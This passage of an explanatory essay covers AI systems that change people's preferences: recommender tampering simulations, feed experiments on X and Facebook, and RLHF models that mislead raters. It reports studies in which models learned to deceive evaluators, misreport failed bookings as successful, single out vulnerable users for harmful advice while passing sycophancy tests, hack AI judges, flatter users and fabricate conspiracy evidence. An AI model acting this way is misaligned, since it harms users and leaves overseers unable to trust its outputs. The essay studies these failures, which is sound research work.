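The team concludes that each of the eight objectives either risks causing undesirable influence or is too cautious to be practical. Their examples are tiny and invented, so they can prove that an objective can fail but not how often it would fail in practice. The team also had to judge for itself which results were undesirable. On the other hand, designers in the model know exactly how people would score everything and how their minds would change, while real designers know far less.

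The team is still cautiously optimistic. People have no general theory of how to help a friend whose wishes change, but they usually manage to help in ways that they and the friend both find acceptable. AI assistants might be able to do the same even if no one has found the best possible objective.

### The same numbers with a different story

The team also argues against any general formula, including a ninth objective, that uses only the structure of the model. In another example, Diana is tired and scrolling through bad news on her couch. An AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise, which gives her energy, or leave her alone, which leaves her tired. The tired Diana rates a nudge −100 and being left alone +10. The energised Diana rates a nudge +100 and being left alone −100, and she wants the trainer to nudge her even when she is tired and doesn't want it to.

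Diana's scores and transitions are the same as Bob's, so any formula that uses only scores and transitions must give the same result for both. Yet many people who object to converting Bob would be glad if someone got Diana off the couch.

The contrast could be sharper, because Diana may have a right to be left alone and the paper itself marks the policy of nudging her as hard to assess. Elsa's case is clearer. Suppose a system can show her authentic records proving that the cult's founder invented its doctrines. While she believes in the cult, she rates seeing them at −100 and being left alone at +10. After seeing them, she rates seeing them at +100 and wants the system to show them to her again if she relapses. Without reminders, she drifts back into the cult. The numbers are the same as Bob's, but the influence looks legitimate.

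If a single system might interact with either Bob or Elsa, any formula based only on the scores and transitions will be wrong about one of them. A designer could write a separate formula for each person, but nobody can do that for the thousands of such cases that a general assistant or a social network handles.

People's preferences before and after a change may therefore not be enough to tell whether the change was legitimate. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion about AI systems that learn from people's moral judgements, which can shift over time. It argues that such systems should ideally follow legitimate changes and might ignore illegitimate ones, which requires understanding the mechanisms behind the changes. For instance, a later judgement might deserve more weight if it reflects a better-formed preference, and less if the person no longer considered all the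 information.

### Putting the history into the outcome

Defenders of the outcome criterion can reply that these descriptions leave out too much, because in ordinary life how something came about is often part of the result. A runner who wins by taking a shortcut hasn't achieved the same thing as one who runs the whole course. Likewise, "Bob believes conspiracy theories because a system fed them to him" and "Elsa left the cult because she saw the evidence" are different outcomes, and a good scoring rule could treat them differently.

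The team proves that for any *U* a designer chooses, there is an ordinary decision process with a single fixed reward function and the same best policies. Each state in this process contains the entire history so far, and the whole reward comes at the end, so the reward can depend on every step that led to the result.

But recording the history isn't enough to distinguish Bob's case from Elsa's, because in the model both histories contain only the system's second action and the change in the person's values. The history would also have to include details such as whether the material was true and whether the person could have checked it. The process criterion is based on these details, so the outcome theorist needs something like that criterion to decide which of them should affect the score.

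The two views could still disagree. If manipulation is just one more bad feature of an outcome, a system should presumably manipulate one person whenever this prevents five others from being manipulated. Someone who thinks people have a right not to be manipulated can reject that conclusion. An outcome theorist could reject it too by giving special weight to the system's own manipulation, but the theory would then look even more like the process criterion.

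The outcome can also include people's preferences about how they change. The team suggests letting reward functions score the move from one set of values to another. The original Bob could then give a very low score to being converted by fabricated videos and a high score to being convinced by evidence, and the system could respect his wishes without a general theory of manipulation. Franklin and colleagues think any ethics of preference change should consider such higher-order preferences, although they warn that a weak one shouldn't automatically override a strong ordinary preference.

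The converted Bob will also have preferences about this, so we might again have to choose between him and the earlier Bob. But they may both say they want to change their minds only in response to the truth, and the converted Bob might add that this is what happened to him. In that case we need to check whether the videos were true, but we don't need to decide which Bob has authority.

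## Recommender systems

When a recommender system turns someone into a conspiracy theorist, the false claims are in videos that other people made. The system only selects what the person sees next.

### How changing users can pay

A recommender can increase its reward by finding things a user already likes. It can also do so by changing what the user likes. Suppose a news site trains its recommender to maximise each user's clicks over a month:

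1. The system recommends a post.
2. Reading the post slightly changes the user's interests.
3. The changed interests make the user more likely to click on posts of a certain kind.
4. The system recommends more posts of that kind and gets the extra clicks.
5. Training strengthens the choices that led to a high total, including the first one.

A recommender system can learn to change its users without being instructed to and without any concept of a person, but its planning horizon must be longer than one click.

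A system rewarded for predicting clicks can also gain by making people more predictable. If a man clicks on sport and politics equally often, the best guess about his next click is right half the time. If he comes to choose politics nine times out of ten, the best guess is right 90% of the time, although the system is no better at predicting his earlier choices. Its accuracy would also improve if it drove him off the site and kept only the users who were already predictable.

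### The first simulations

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, distinguished having an incentive to change users from acting on it. In their terms, an incentive is *present* if changing users would improve the system's score. It is *hidden* if the system wouldn't learn to act on it even with unlimited training, for example because only the next click counts in its training. Otherwise it is *revealed*, and the system *pursues* it if it does what the incentive favours.

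The researchers worried that a harmless-looking change to the training method could reveal a hidden incentive, so they built a simulated news site to test this. Whenever the recommender put an article at the top of the page, the user became more interested in that topic. Users came back more often if they liked the top article and less often if they didn't. Ordinary training taught each recommender only to predict the next click. In a second version, 20 recommenders also competed, and after every ten steps the procedure replaced the least accurate fifth with copies of the most accurate fifth. A recommender that happened to have made its audience more predictable would tend to score well and get copied, even though its own training had never rewarded it for doing so.

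Across 20 trials, the competing recommenders became accurate sooner, and their users' interests changed faster and further. The extra change appeared only in recommenders that were more than 60% accurate. Less accurate ones changed their users less than ordinarily trained recommenders did.

Krueger and colleagues assumed in their simulation that recommendations change people, so it can't test whether they do. It does show that designing a system to look only one step ahead may not be enough to prevent it from changing people if another process selects among systems over a longer period. Carroll and colleagues suggest that a company's routine retraining and tuning might have a similar effect by favouring the most profitable versions.

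Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, studied recommenders designed to plan ahead. They called it *user tampering* when such a system manipulates users' opinions to increase their long-term engagement. They also proposed a test that compares what the system learns to recommend with what it would have learned from the same training if recommendations couldn't change anyone's preferences. If the two differ, the system is exploiting its influence on users.

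Their simulated recommender made 30 recommendations to each user, each time from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. The "strong left" user initially clicked on 40% of left-wing posts and 10% of the others. Each right-wing post made this user more likely to click on left-wing ones, up to a limit of 75%. Left-wing posts likewise made right-wing users more likely to click on right-wing ones.

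The system learned a strategy with three phases. For roughly the first quarter of the session, it identified which side the user was on. In the second quarter, it mostly showed posts from the opposing side, which got few clicks but made the user more partisan. In the second half, it showed posts the user agreed with. It didn't change the centrist's opinions because it had no way to do so.

The second phase can raise the total number of clicks. Showing the strong left user left-wing posts from start to finish would get about 12 clicks. If the user reached the 75% limit by the halfway point, the last 15 posts alone would get about 11.

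That isn't a large gain, and a much cruder program earned a similar reward. It recommended sources at random for the first third of the session and then stuck with whichever had done best, so it polarised users only by accident. Kasirzadeh and Evans found it worrying that training kept producing the tampering strategy when a safer one did about as well. But they had deliberately chosen an algorithm that in theory converges on the best strategy, however small its advantage. The systems that platforms use have no such guarantee, so they might learn a safer strategy or a worse one.

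Kasirzadeh and Evans said their model was highly abstract. Its training used five invented users, whose opinions changed only because of what the system showed them.

### Field experiments on feeds

Recent experiments have tested whether feeds change real people. Most concern American politics, and many measure *affective polarization*, which is hostility towards supporters of the other party.

In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024; final version in *Science*, November 2025), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues studied 1,256 American users of X in the summer of 2024. A browser extension used a language model to find political posts that expressed at least four of eight hostile or antidemocratic attitudes, such as support for partisan violence. After three days with no changes, the extension moved these posts down some participants'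 feeds and added more of them to others' feeds for a week. Control groups kept their usual feeds.

People who saw fewer hostile posts were 2.11 points warmer towards the other party than their control group, on a scale from 0 to 100. People who saw more were 2.48 points cooler. Piccardi and colleagues compare these effects to about three years of the long-term rise in American polarization, but the estimates are imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for the first runs from 0.15 to 4.06 points, so the true effect could be close to zero or nearly twice the estimate. Participants who saw fewer hostile posts also reported less anger and sadness while scrolling, but emotions did not differ significantly in the survey after the experiment.

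They also note that earlier field experiments on exposure to the other party's content found both increases and decreases in polarization. The user tampering simulation assumed that such exposure always polarizes people who have taken a side, so its second phase might fail with real users.

In the summer of 2023, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues randomly assigned 4,965 American users of X to spend about seven weeks with either its algorithmic feed or a chronological one, which shows posts from the accounts a person follows, newest first (*The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, 2026). Among people who had been using the chronological feed, those who switched to the algorithm became 0.12 standard deviations more conservative on an index of opinions about policy and current events. For example, 25% of those who switched thought the criminal investigations into Donald Trump were unacceptable,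 compared with 20% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Switching from the algorithm to the chronological feed had no detectable effect on these opinions. Neither switch affected party loyalty or affective polarization.

The difference between the effects of switching the algorithm on and switching it off may be due to the accounts people follow. The algorithm promoted posts by political activists and showed far fewer from news organisations. People who switched to it were more likely to start following conservative activists, and those accounts stay in a person's feed after the algorithm is switched off. But only about 1,200 participants had started on the chronological feed, which they must have chosen over the default. They might have reacted differently from other users for reasons Gauthier and colleagues couldn't measure.

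*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026), the longest of these experiments, followed 9,386 people on Facebook, Reddit and X for six months around the 2024 presidential election. It compared the platforms' default rankings with five alternatives. One promoted posts that showed qualities such as curiosity and compassion, and another added news from 95 credible sources across the political spectrum. On average, the alternatives reduced an index of affective polarization by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other one shrank by about 1.5 points out of 100.

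That is a tiny effect by most standards. Stray and colleagues found no effect on well-being, news knowledge, empathy for the other side or support for partisan violence, and participants reported slightly worse experiences on social media. The extension worked only on desktop computers, so people who also used their phones still saw the normal feeds there. Stray and colleagues expect a larger effect if a platform adopted such a ranking itself, partly because people who post would adapt to it, but nobody has tested this prediction.

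Several other experiments found no effect on political attitudes. Stray and colleagues summarise research with Meta in which changes to Facebook and Instagram, such as restoring chronological feeds or showing fewer posts from like-minded sources, had no effect on polarisation. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports four experiments with nearly 9,000 people on a site that imitated YouTube, in which more partisan recommendations had no detectable polarising effect.

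These null results rule out less than they might seem to. The Meta experiments removed the algorithm for people who had already used it, and removing it on X had no effect either. Participants in the YouTube experiments watched for an average of 23 minutes, according to the University of Pennsylvania's *Naturalistic experiments on YouTube*. *Algorithmic recommendations have limited effects on polarization* (Liu, Baum and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of that research, also warned that academic experiments can detect only effects above a certain size. Even so, if a few sessions of partisan videos regularly transformed people's politics, experiments this large should have detected it.

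### Changed attitudes, values and incentives

A person can come to dislike the other party a little less without caring about anything new. Piccardi and colleagues asked participants about their personal values before the experiment, but left those questions out of the final survey. The X experiment's closest measure of values was people's ranking of political priorities, which reflects what matters to them as well as what they believe. Those who switched to the algorithm moved 0.11 standard deviations towards conservative priorities, such as crime and immigration. But they answered while they were still using the algorithm, so we don't know whether the change would have lasted.

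The University of St.Gallen, where one of the researchers works, suggests that opinions on current issues may shift faster than deeper political identities, which could take much longer than a few weeks to change. That is plausible, but the same explanation could be given for almost any null result. For now, there is decent evidence that feeds can slightly change political attitudes, and very little evidence on whether they cause lasting changes in values.

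The experiments also don't show that any platform's system changed people *because* doing so was profitable. In two of them, researchers designed the rankings that changed people's attitudes. X's own algorithm increased engagement and changed opinions, but the change in opinions may have been a side effect of showing people popular posts. Piccardi and colleagues found that hostile political posts got no more engagement than moderate ones, which is some evidence that X didn't have much to gain from hostility in particular.

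Outsiders can't easily settle this. Kasirzadeh and Evans's test requires comparing a system with one trained the same way in a world where users' preferences couldn't change. Even an approximation would require access to the real system, and Carroll and colleagues noted in 2023 that Twitter had published parts of its recommendation code but not the trained models. They also observed that platforms such as YouTube and Meta seemed to be considering systems that optimise long-term measures, partly to reduce clickbait. Optimising over longer periods would give those systems more opportunity to score higher by changing people.

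### Posts that users can judge and a selection they can't

The route is unobjectionable, since people read the posts on a screen, and both route and bandwidth are the same whether the system moves hostile posts up or down. Recommender systems meet the process criterion only in part. A woman who reads an angry post about the other party can ask whether the accusation is fair, look for a source or decide that the writer is a crank. Her response to each post may be fully sensitive to reasons. But she can't tell how many calmer posts the system ranked below the point where she stopped scrolling. If she concludes from an evening's reading that her opponents are getting worse, she is relying on a sample without knowing how the system chose it.

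People don't seem to notice when the sample changes. About 74% of Piccardi and colleagues' participants said they had noticed no effect on their experience of X, and the others guessed at changes that the researchers hadn't made. Chenyan Jia, one of the researchers, told Northeastern University that "basically you can't notice anything in terms of the reranking". She also stressed that the team removed nothing. Reranking differs from censorship in that respect, but ranking a post so low that nobody scrolls to it has much the same effect as removing it.

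Newspaper editors also select what people read, and readers don't see the stories they reject. But all of a newspaper's readers get the same front page, so they can compare it with a rival's and critics can point out what it omits, whereas only one person sees a personal feed. An editor can also choose a story because it is important, while a system trained purely on engagement is indifferent to reasons in Klenk's sense and selects a post because similar users tend to click on it.

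Rankings can differ in legitimacy even when users can't see how any of them work. Adding reliable news at least gives people information they can use to reach their own conclusions. Moving hostile posts down is harder to judge, because it could either correct a distorted sample or hide how angry many people really are. A ranking designed to make people warmer towards their opponents, whether or not those opponents deserve it, would have much the same fault as one designed to make them colder.

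### What the user would have seen otherwise

Judging a feed by its outcome requires a comparison, and the result for X's algorithm depends on which one is used. In 2023, the algorithm had no detectable effect on affective polarization compared with a chronological feed. In 2024, the usual feed left people about 2 points colder towards the other party than a version that showed 91% fewer hostile posts. These results are compatible because a chronological feed can also contain plenty of hostility if a person follows angry people.

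Carroll and colleagues list other possible comparisons, including random recommendations, a competitor's system and not using any platform. None of them is neutral. A platform that takes the chronological feed as its standard, for instance, treats that feed's effects on people as harmless.

The verdict also depends on whether we use a person's earlier or later values, since a man who became more conservative on X may be glad of it even if his earlier self would have been dismayed. The welfare standard gives little reason to object so far, since neither Gauthier and colleagues nor Stray and colleagues detected an effect on well-being. But a small political shift could affect an election without making any individual voter better or worse off.

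### Control over the feed

Giving users control over a selection they can't assess may not be enough, because people who keep a default setting haven't necessarily chosen it. X users could already choose between the two feeds in 2023, but 76% of participants in the X experiment had been using the algorithmic feed, which was the default.

The option to switch off the algorithm also protects users less than it appears to. Someone who tries the algorithm, starts following several activists and then switches it off will still see the activists' posts. In one respect this is better than the original situation, because the user chose those accounts, knows who they are and can unfollow them. But the algorithm determined which accounts the user came across, so turning it off does not undo the effects of its past selections.

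A more informative kind of control lets people see how the selection affects their feed. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) describes a feed that ranks posts from a person's own timeline using weights based on a survey of that person's values. In the experiment, participants saw this feed next to the one ranked for engagement. A user who sees both can notice which posts one ranking places high and the other places low, which is impossible with a single feed. The values-based ranking also reflects something the user has said they care about.

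The platform still has to set the weights. Keeping them fixed risks reward lock-in, while updated weights may partly reflect the feed's own influence. Carroll and colleagues suggest asking people how they want to be influenced, for example how much time they would like to spend on Facebook next month, and asking later whether they approve of any change. They acknowledge that platforms have a conflict of interest, since a user may want to spend less time on the platform than the company would like.

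People can also consent to being changed. Carroll and colleagues describe someone who asks a recommender to get them to learn more mathematics. The system would be trying to change that person's interests, and could be very good at it, but the person would know the aim and could call it off. Finley would have had much less to object to if the site had offered to introduce unfamiliar music, said that it was trying jazz, and provided a stop button.

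## Models that influence the people who rate them

A rater's job is to supply the training signal by reading and judging what the model wrote, whereas a recommender's users mostly aren't thinking about its training when they click. The rater's values are meant to shape the model, so that raters who care about honesty make it more honest. But the reward depends on the rater's verdict, and an answer can change that verdict without being any better, in which case training rewards the model for influencing the rater.

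That influence could be a passing error of judgement, as when a rater approves a wrong answer because it is well argued. The rater still wants correct answers and would withdraw the approval on learning of the mistake. The influence could also be a lasting change in the rater's standards, as when someone comes to care less about honesty and knowingly approves evasive answers. Only the lasting change is a value change, and nearly all the evidence is about passing errors.

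### Two experiments from 2024

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether RLHF makes a model better at a task or only more convincing. In one task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long text and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer, and ten students had ten minutes to judge each program and could run their own tests.

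After RLHF, the share of answers that the readers approved rose by 6.0 or 9.4 percentage points, depending on the reward used, and the share of programs that the students approved rose by 14.3 points, but correctness barely improved. People also missed more of the errors. Among items the model got wrong both before and after training, the share people accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1% and from 46.7% to 70.2% in the two reading settings, and from 29.6% to 47.9% for programs.

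These errors were temporary. Wen and colleagues paid the readers $3 for a correct verdict and $1.50 for a wrong one, and nothing suggests that anyone came to care less about being right. The evaluators' verdicts also weren't used to train the model. Its reward came from automatic stand-ins for human judgement, such as whether a program passed the two easiest tests.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied feedback from users instead of paid raters. They trained small language models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. The conversations covered personal problems, travel and other bookings, decisions about risky behaviour, and politics. The models had already been through safety training and mostly behaved well at first. Within a few rounds, they were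 encouraging harmful behaviour, reporting failed bookings as successful and agreeing with extreme political views.

The researchers then changed the conversations about personal problems so that only 2% of users were likely to reward harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise those users and give them harmful encouragement, while giving the rest appropriate advice. Standard tests for toxic language and for *sycophancy*, the habit of telling people what they want to hear, showed no difference from the original model.

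Williams and colleagues wrote the weakness into their simulated users, so the experiment shows that training can find a weakness, but not how common it is among real people. They also point out that paid raters should be harder to exploit. Unless the raters chat with the model themselves, it usually knows nothing about the person who will judge an answer, so it can learn only what works on raters in general.

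Drawing up to 75% of the training data from safety examples did little to fix the problem. Using another model to filter out harmful conversations often helped, but in the booking conversations the trained model stopped lying about failed bookings and began talking users out of booking.

### A disputed result

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious problems in the code behind the reading experiment. The code cut the texts so short that about 86–88% of the questions could not be answered from what remained. The scoring models that supplied the reward never received any of the text, so they could score only how good an argument sounded.

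They reran one of the two reading settings with the full text restored, a newer model and a prompt that asked it to reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the model's reward no longer rose while its accuracy fell. When they kept the newer model but cut the texts again, the model learned little, though its accuracy didn't fall as reward rose.

The critics didn't repeat the part of the study with human evaluators, and they accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead. Wen and colleagues defended their design in a response published with *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, another version of the critique. They argue that many developers do cut long texts, and that real raters with only a few minutes can't check long articles either.

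The critique leaves the size of the effect in ordinary RLHF very uncertain. It also suggests that the problem is more likely when the scoring model lacks access to the text. Correct answers earned high scores once the model had that access, but without it the model had no way to reward a correct answer over an equally persuasive wrong one.

Work with AI judges supports the same conclusion, and it lets researchers track a judge's reliability throughout training. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model on maths problems, with a weaker AI model as the judge. As training went on, the reward rose while the model's accuracy fell, and the judge got worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. The researchers had frozen the judge, so its additional mistakes can't be due to a change in its standards.

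In a second version, a critic tried to convince the judge that each answer was wrong. The judge stayed reliable for much longer, and accuracy peaked at 74.7% instead of 72.6%. A model rewarded directly for correct answers reached 77.3%. The critic had a word limit because in early trials without one, its critiques kept getting longer and it won almost every time.

### How raters' preferences produce sycophancy

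Raters sometimes prefer the wrong responses even when nobody has misled them. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) shows mathematically how training can turn raters' mild preference into a strong tendency in the model.

Suppose that when users state a false belief, the original model agrees 20% of the time. When raters see one answer that agrees and one that corrects the mistake, they choose the agreeing one 60% of the time, which is odds of 1.5 to 1. The standard scoring model, Bradley–Terry, converts these odds into a reward difference of ln 1.5, or about 0.41. Training then increases the reward while limiting how far the model moves from the original. In the ideal case, it multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(βr), where *r* is the answer's reward and β is the strength of the training, and rescales the results to add up to 1.

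Training therefore multiplies the odds of agreement by 1.5^β. The model agrees 27% of the time with β = 1 and 65% of the time with β = 5, although the raters' preference is no stronger. If the raters had preferred the correction by the same margin, training with β = 5 would have cut agreement to about 3%.

Shapira and colleagues tested whether publicly available scoring models score replies higher when they agree with a user who favours a wrong answer to a factual question. For each question, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user. The agreeing replies had the higher average score on about 30–40% of the questions. Picking the highest-scoring of many replies made a model more sycophantic on those questions and less sycophantic on the others.

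Raters might prefer agreement because it seems supportive, or because they share the user's mistake. If shared mistakes matter much, Shapira and colleagues expect more sycophancy when the person who wrote the question also rates the answer. This is only a conjecture, but if it is right, training on users' feedback would tend to produce more sycophancy, since users nearly always rate answers to their own questions.

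OpenAI met this problem in April 2025, when it released an update to ChatGPT that flattered people, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. It began withdrawing the update three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update included a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. A few expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but the users who tried it before launch seemed to like it, and OpenAI released it.

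A reward can predict approval very well and still be a poor measure of quality. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a scoring model that predicts how often users will give a reply a "love" reaction. Across ten past updates, its predictions had a correlation of 0.95 with the real rate, but according to the paper, using this reward alone would give too much weight to a positive tone. In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), more than 80% of a model's answers got the top rating after RLHF, a 48% increase. Misleading language also became more common, including *paltering*, or misleading people with true statements, as the friend with the list of plane crashes did.

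### A search without an intention

A model can learn to mislead raters without any intent to deceive, just as a recommender can change its users without any concept of a person. If an answer's wording happens to make raters overlook a mistake, the answer gets a higher reward, and training makes similar wording more likely. After thousands of rounds, the model may be very good at hiding mistakes. Natural selection produced orchids that look like female bees in much the same way.

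This matters for Christiano's work on reward engineering, the design of rewards that lead a system to do what its overseer wants. One hope was that an overseer who could inspect a model's reasoning would notice if it included planning an attack. A critic objected that there may be no such plan. The model's reasoning might be about something unrelated but happen to trigger a flaw in the overseer's judgement, and it might take that form only because training rewarded the result.

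A defender of the approach answered that training changes models gradually, so an overseer could compare successive versions and catch an attack while it was still developing. This would help if the overseer could recognise the early stages, but early sycophancy looks like ordinary politeness. An overseer who finds the later versions charming is also unlikely to object to them.

A search for bad intentions might find little in Williams and colleagues' models. When the researchers let a model reason in private before replying, it almost always justified its harmful advice as good for the user. Sometimes the reasoning was openly manipulative, with the user's supposed benefit as the excuse. Such reasoning may not reflect what produced the answer, so it can't show whether the model intended anything.

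### Changes in raters' standards

Ordinary RLHF gives a model little incentive to change its raters' standards permanently. Suppose an answer makes a rater more tolerant of flattery. The rater will score later flattering answers higher, but training credits the first answer only with its own rating. Krueger and colleagues call this kind of incentive hidden. It could be revealed if people rated whole conversations, or if a company kept whichever version of its model pleased users most over several months. Williams and colleagues tried conversations of up to ten steps, but training became too unstable to produce much more harm than it had with one or two steps.

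Raters' standards do change, however. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, analysed about 1.26 million votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two unnamed models. They looked only at pairs of models that stayed the same from May 2023 to August 2024. Voters rated both answers as bad in an average of 17.1% of votes, and this share rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. It rose by 1.90 points a month among voters whom the researchers could follow for a month or more, so the arrival of stricter voters can't fully explain the increase. But in 2024, when most of the votes were cast, people who picked a winner chose the stronger model as often at the end as at the start.

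Chen and colleagues think people got used to better AI, although their data can't rule out other influences that grew over the same months. Voters may also have become better at spotting flaws, without demanding more. Either way, this is the best evidence of a lasting change in how people judge AI. The change made people harder to please, and no model received any reward for causing it.

Raters can also learn to ignore superficial signs of quality. *Do Reviewers Still Reward Lexical Complexity?* (2026) found that reviewers for ICLR, a machine-learning conference, stopped giving credit for complex vocabulary around the time ChatGPT made it easy to produce. An automated judge trained on older reviews would keep rewarding it. The scoring models used in RLHF have the same weakness, because they preserve the preferences raters had when developers collected the data.

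The work itself might also affect raters' judgement in less welcome ways. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) proposes that people who spend a long time rating distressing material come to prefer answers that simply validate the user's feelings. So far this is a hypothesis with a list of predictions. If it is right, strain makes raters more lenient towards validating answers, whether or not any model has learned to exploit that.

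### How the criteria judge influence on raters

Under the channel criterion, almost nothing about this influence is objectionable. Raters read text on a screen and send back very little information. A comparison usually has three possible results (the first answer is better, the second is better, or neither), which is at most 1.6 bits, and a thumbs-up or thumbs-down is one bit. Training still gives models an incentive to influence raters, because one bit is enough to record which answer a rater preferred, and developers collect a great many of these ratings.

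A low-bandwidth overseer instead restricts what the judge reads. Kenton and colleagues similarly set a word limit in their debates, which worked at up to 150 words. 150 words carry about 390 bits on the low estimate for English, nearly four times the level at which Christiano felt fairly unsafe. The limit helped by keeping the two sides evenly matched, but Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that it also stopped the critic from explaining complicated objections.

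Under the process criterion, the fault is winning approval through something other than merit. The readers in Wen and colleagues' study were trying to find the right answer, so an answer that persuaded them by sounding right defeated the purpose of asking them. What counts as merit depends on the task, so warmth is a good reason to prefer one reply to a grieving person over another but not a reason to approve a faulty program.

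The criterion also allows some influences on raters. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, trained people to judge short clips of a simple driving game by a particular standard. One group, for example, learned to judge by the points scored during the clip, and another by how far the driving fell short of the best possible. People's choices moved towards the standard they had learned, but the effect disappeared when they had to apply it in a new setting. The researchers wanted to change how people expressed their preferences and left their values alone. An employer who explains to raters what to look for gives them a reason to judge differently, unlike a model that has learned what they tend to overlook.

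The outcome criterion fails if it measures success by the rater's approval, because the training has distorted that approval. OpenAI's users, for example, liked the sycophantic update. Asking for feedback later can help. In *RLHS* (2025), evaluators gave feedback after seeing the simulated consequences of an AI consultant's advice. Training on this feedback produced advice that served people better than training on immediate reactions did, and satisfaction stayed high. But if the advice had changed someone's values, they would judge the consequences by their new values.

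Where answers can be checked independently, those checks are a better measure than people's ratings. When Wen and colleagues trained a model on whether its answers were correct, its wrong answers misled people far less often. Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting points whenever a model agrees with a user's false belief, which requires knowing which beliefs are false. A developer can look up whether a user has named the wrong capital city, but not whether she is wrong to put her career before her family. Kenton and colleagues hope that debate will eventually help with value judgements like this one. They tested it on maths because there they could check whether the judge was still telling right answers from wrong ones.

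## Advice from AI assistants

Someone who asks an assistant for advice wants it to influence her. If the reply doesn't change her thinking at all, it probably wasn't much use. By contrast, nobody asks a recommender to change their politics, and raters only have to judge an answer without following it.

Suppose Nadia, an accountant, asks an assistant whether she should leave a secure job to care for her father, who has dementia. Part of her question is factual, such as how long her savings would last and how easily she could return to accountancy. But she is also asking how much weight to give her career and her father, and the answer could permanently change what she cares about.

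### Three replies to Nadia

The assistant might reply in any of these ways, using about 200 words each time:

- *Balanced reasons.* It sets out what she would gain and lose by leaving, mentions that she could ask to work part-time, and asks what matters most to her.
- *One-sided reasons.* It gives only considerations in favour of leaving, all of them true. Her father would rather stay at home, his good months are limited, and many carers are glad they did it. It omits the damage to her pension and the unpaid leave her employer offers.
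- *Flattery.* Nadia has hinted that she wants to leave, so it calls her an exceptionally loving daughter and tells her to trust her instincts. If she had hinted that she wanted to stay, it would have praised her good sense.

The channel criterion doesn't distinguish between these replies, because Nadia reads all of them on the same screen and 200 words of ordinary English carry about 520 bits regardless of their content.

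The process criterion can distinguish the three replies if it requires both the sender and the receiver to respond to reasons. The balanced reply meets both conditions. Nadia may reason well from what the one-sided reply tells her, but the reply fails the sender's condition because the assistant left out the pension on the grounds that it weakened the case for leaving. The flattering reply does worse, because the praise would have been just as warm if all the reasons had favoured staying.

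What Nadia asked for can change these verdicts. If her brother has already given her every argument against leaving and she asks for the best case on the other side, the one-sided reply is what she wanted, and she knows to allow for its slant. Praise can also give her a relevant reason. If she is hesitating only because she wrongly thinks she is too impatient to look after anyone, it helps to remind her how patient she has been. A balanced reply needn't give both sides equal space. If she would run out of money in three months, a good adviser says so prominently.

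The outcome criterion has a different problem. Nadia might leave her job and be glad of it whichever of the three replies she got, and the criterion would then give no grounds for objecting to any of them. The balanced reply could even have the worst outcome, if it leads her to stay in her job and she regrets that after her father dies. Asking her straight afterwards whether the advice helped would probably favour the flattering reply. Asking her in five years might not settle the matter either, because caring for her father could have changed her values by then.

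### Arguments for false conclusions

One-sided arguments can change people's beliefs substantially, whether or not the conclusion is true. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans each name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and discuss it with a chatbot instructed to argue either for or against it. About nine in ten of the theories were false.

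The first of their four experiments used a version of GPT-4o without its safeguards. On a scale from 0 to 100, people's belief in the theory rose by 13.6 points when the chatbot argued for it and fell by 12.1 points when the chatbot argued against it. The standard GPT-4o, with its safeguards, was also about equally persuasive in both directions. However, arguing for the truth more often produced very large changes. In the first experiment, 16% of people who heard the case against their theory moved by 40 points or more, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it.

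One participant was 49% confident in the theory that the government spreads "chemtrails" from aircraft to control people's behaviour. After GPT-4o supplied fabricated evidence, the participant's confidence rose to 99%. A second conversation then corrected the false claims, and it dropped to 10%. On average, corrections also left people less convinced of the theory than they had been at the start.

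The participants changed their minds when they got what looked like evidence and changed them back when they learned it was false. This suggests that they were responding to reasons both times, and that the fault lay with the sender. But the correction came immediately. People who had believed a theory for a year, and perhaps made friends who shared it, might not give it up so easily.

In another experiment, the researchers told the standard GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments. Arguing for a theory raised belief by only 4.6 points, roughly two-thirds less than before, while arguing against one still lowered it by 11.0. In about 15% of the conversations where it was supposed to promote a theory, the chatbot failed to, often because it began listing accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory. When it did argue for the theory, its effect was 64% as large as the standard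 model's.

Requiring accuracy helped a lot, but a chatbot still misled people with true statements. Only 5.9% of its claims supporting the theories were clearly false, down from 22.8%, but belief still rose by about 5 points in the most accurate quarter of the conversations. The one-sided reply to Nadia would pass any check that examined each claim separately.

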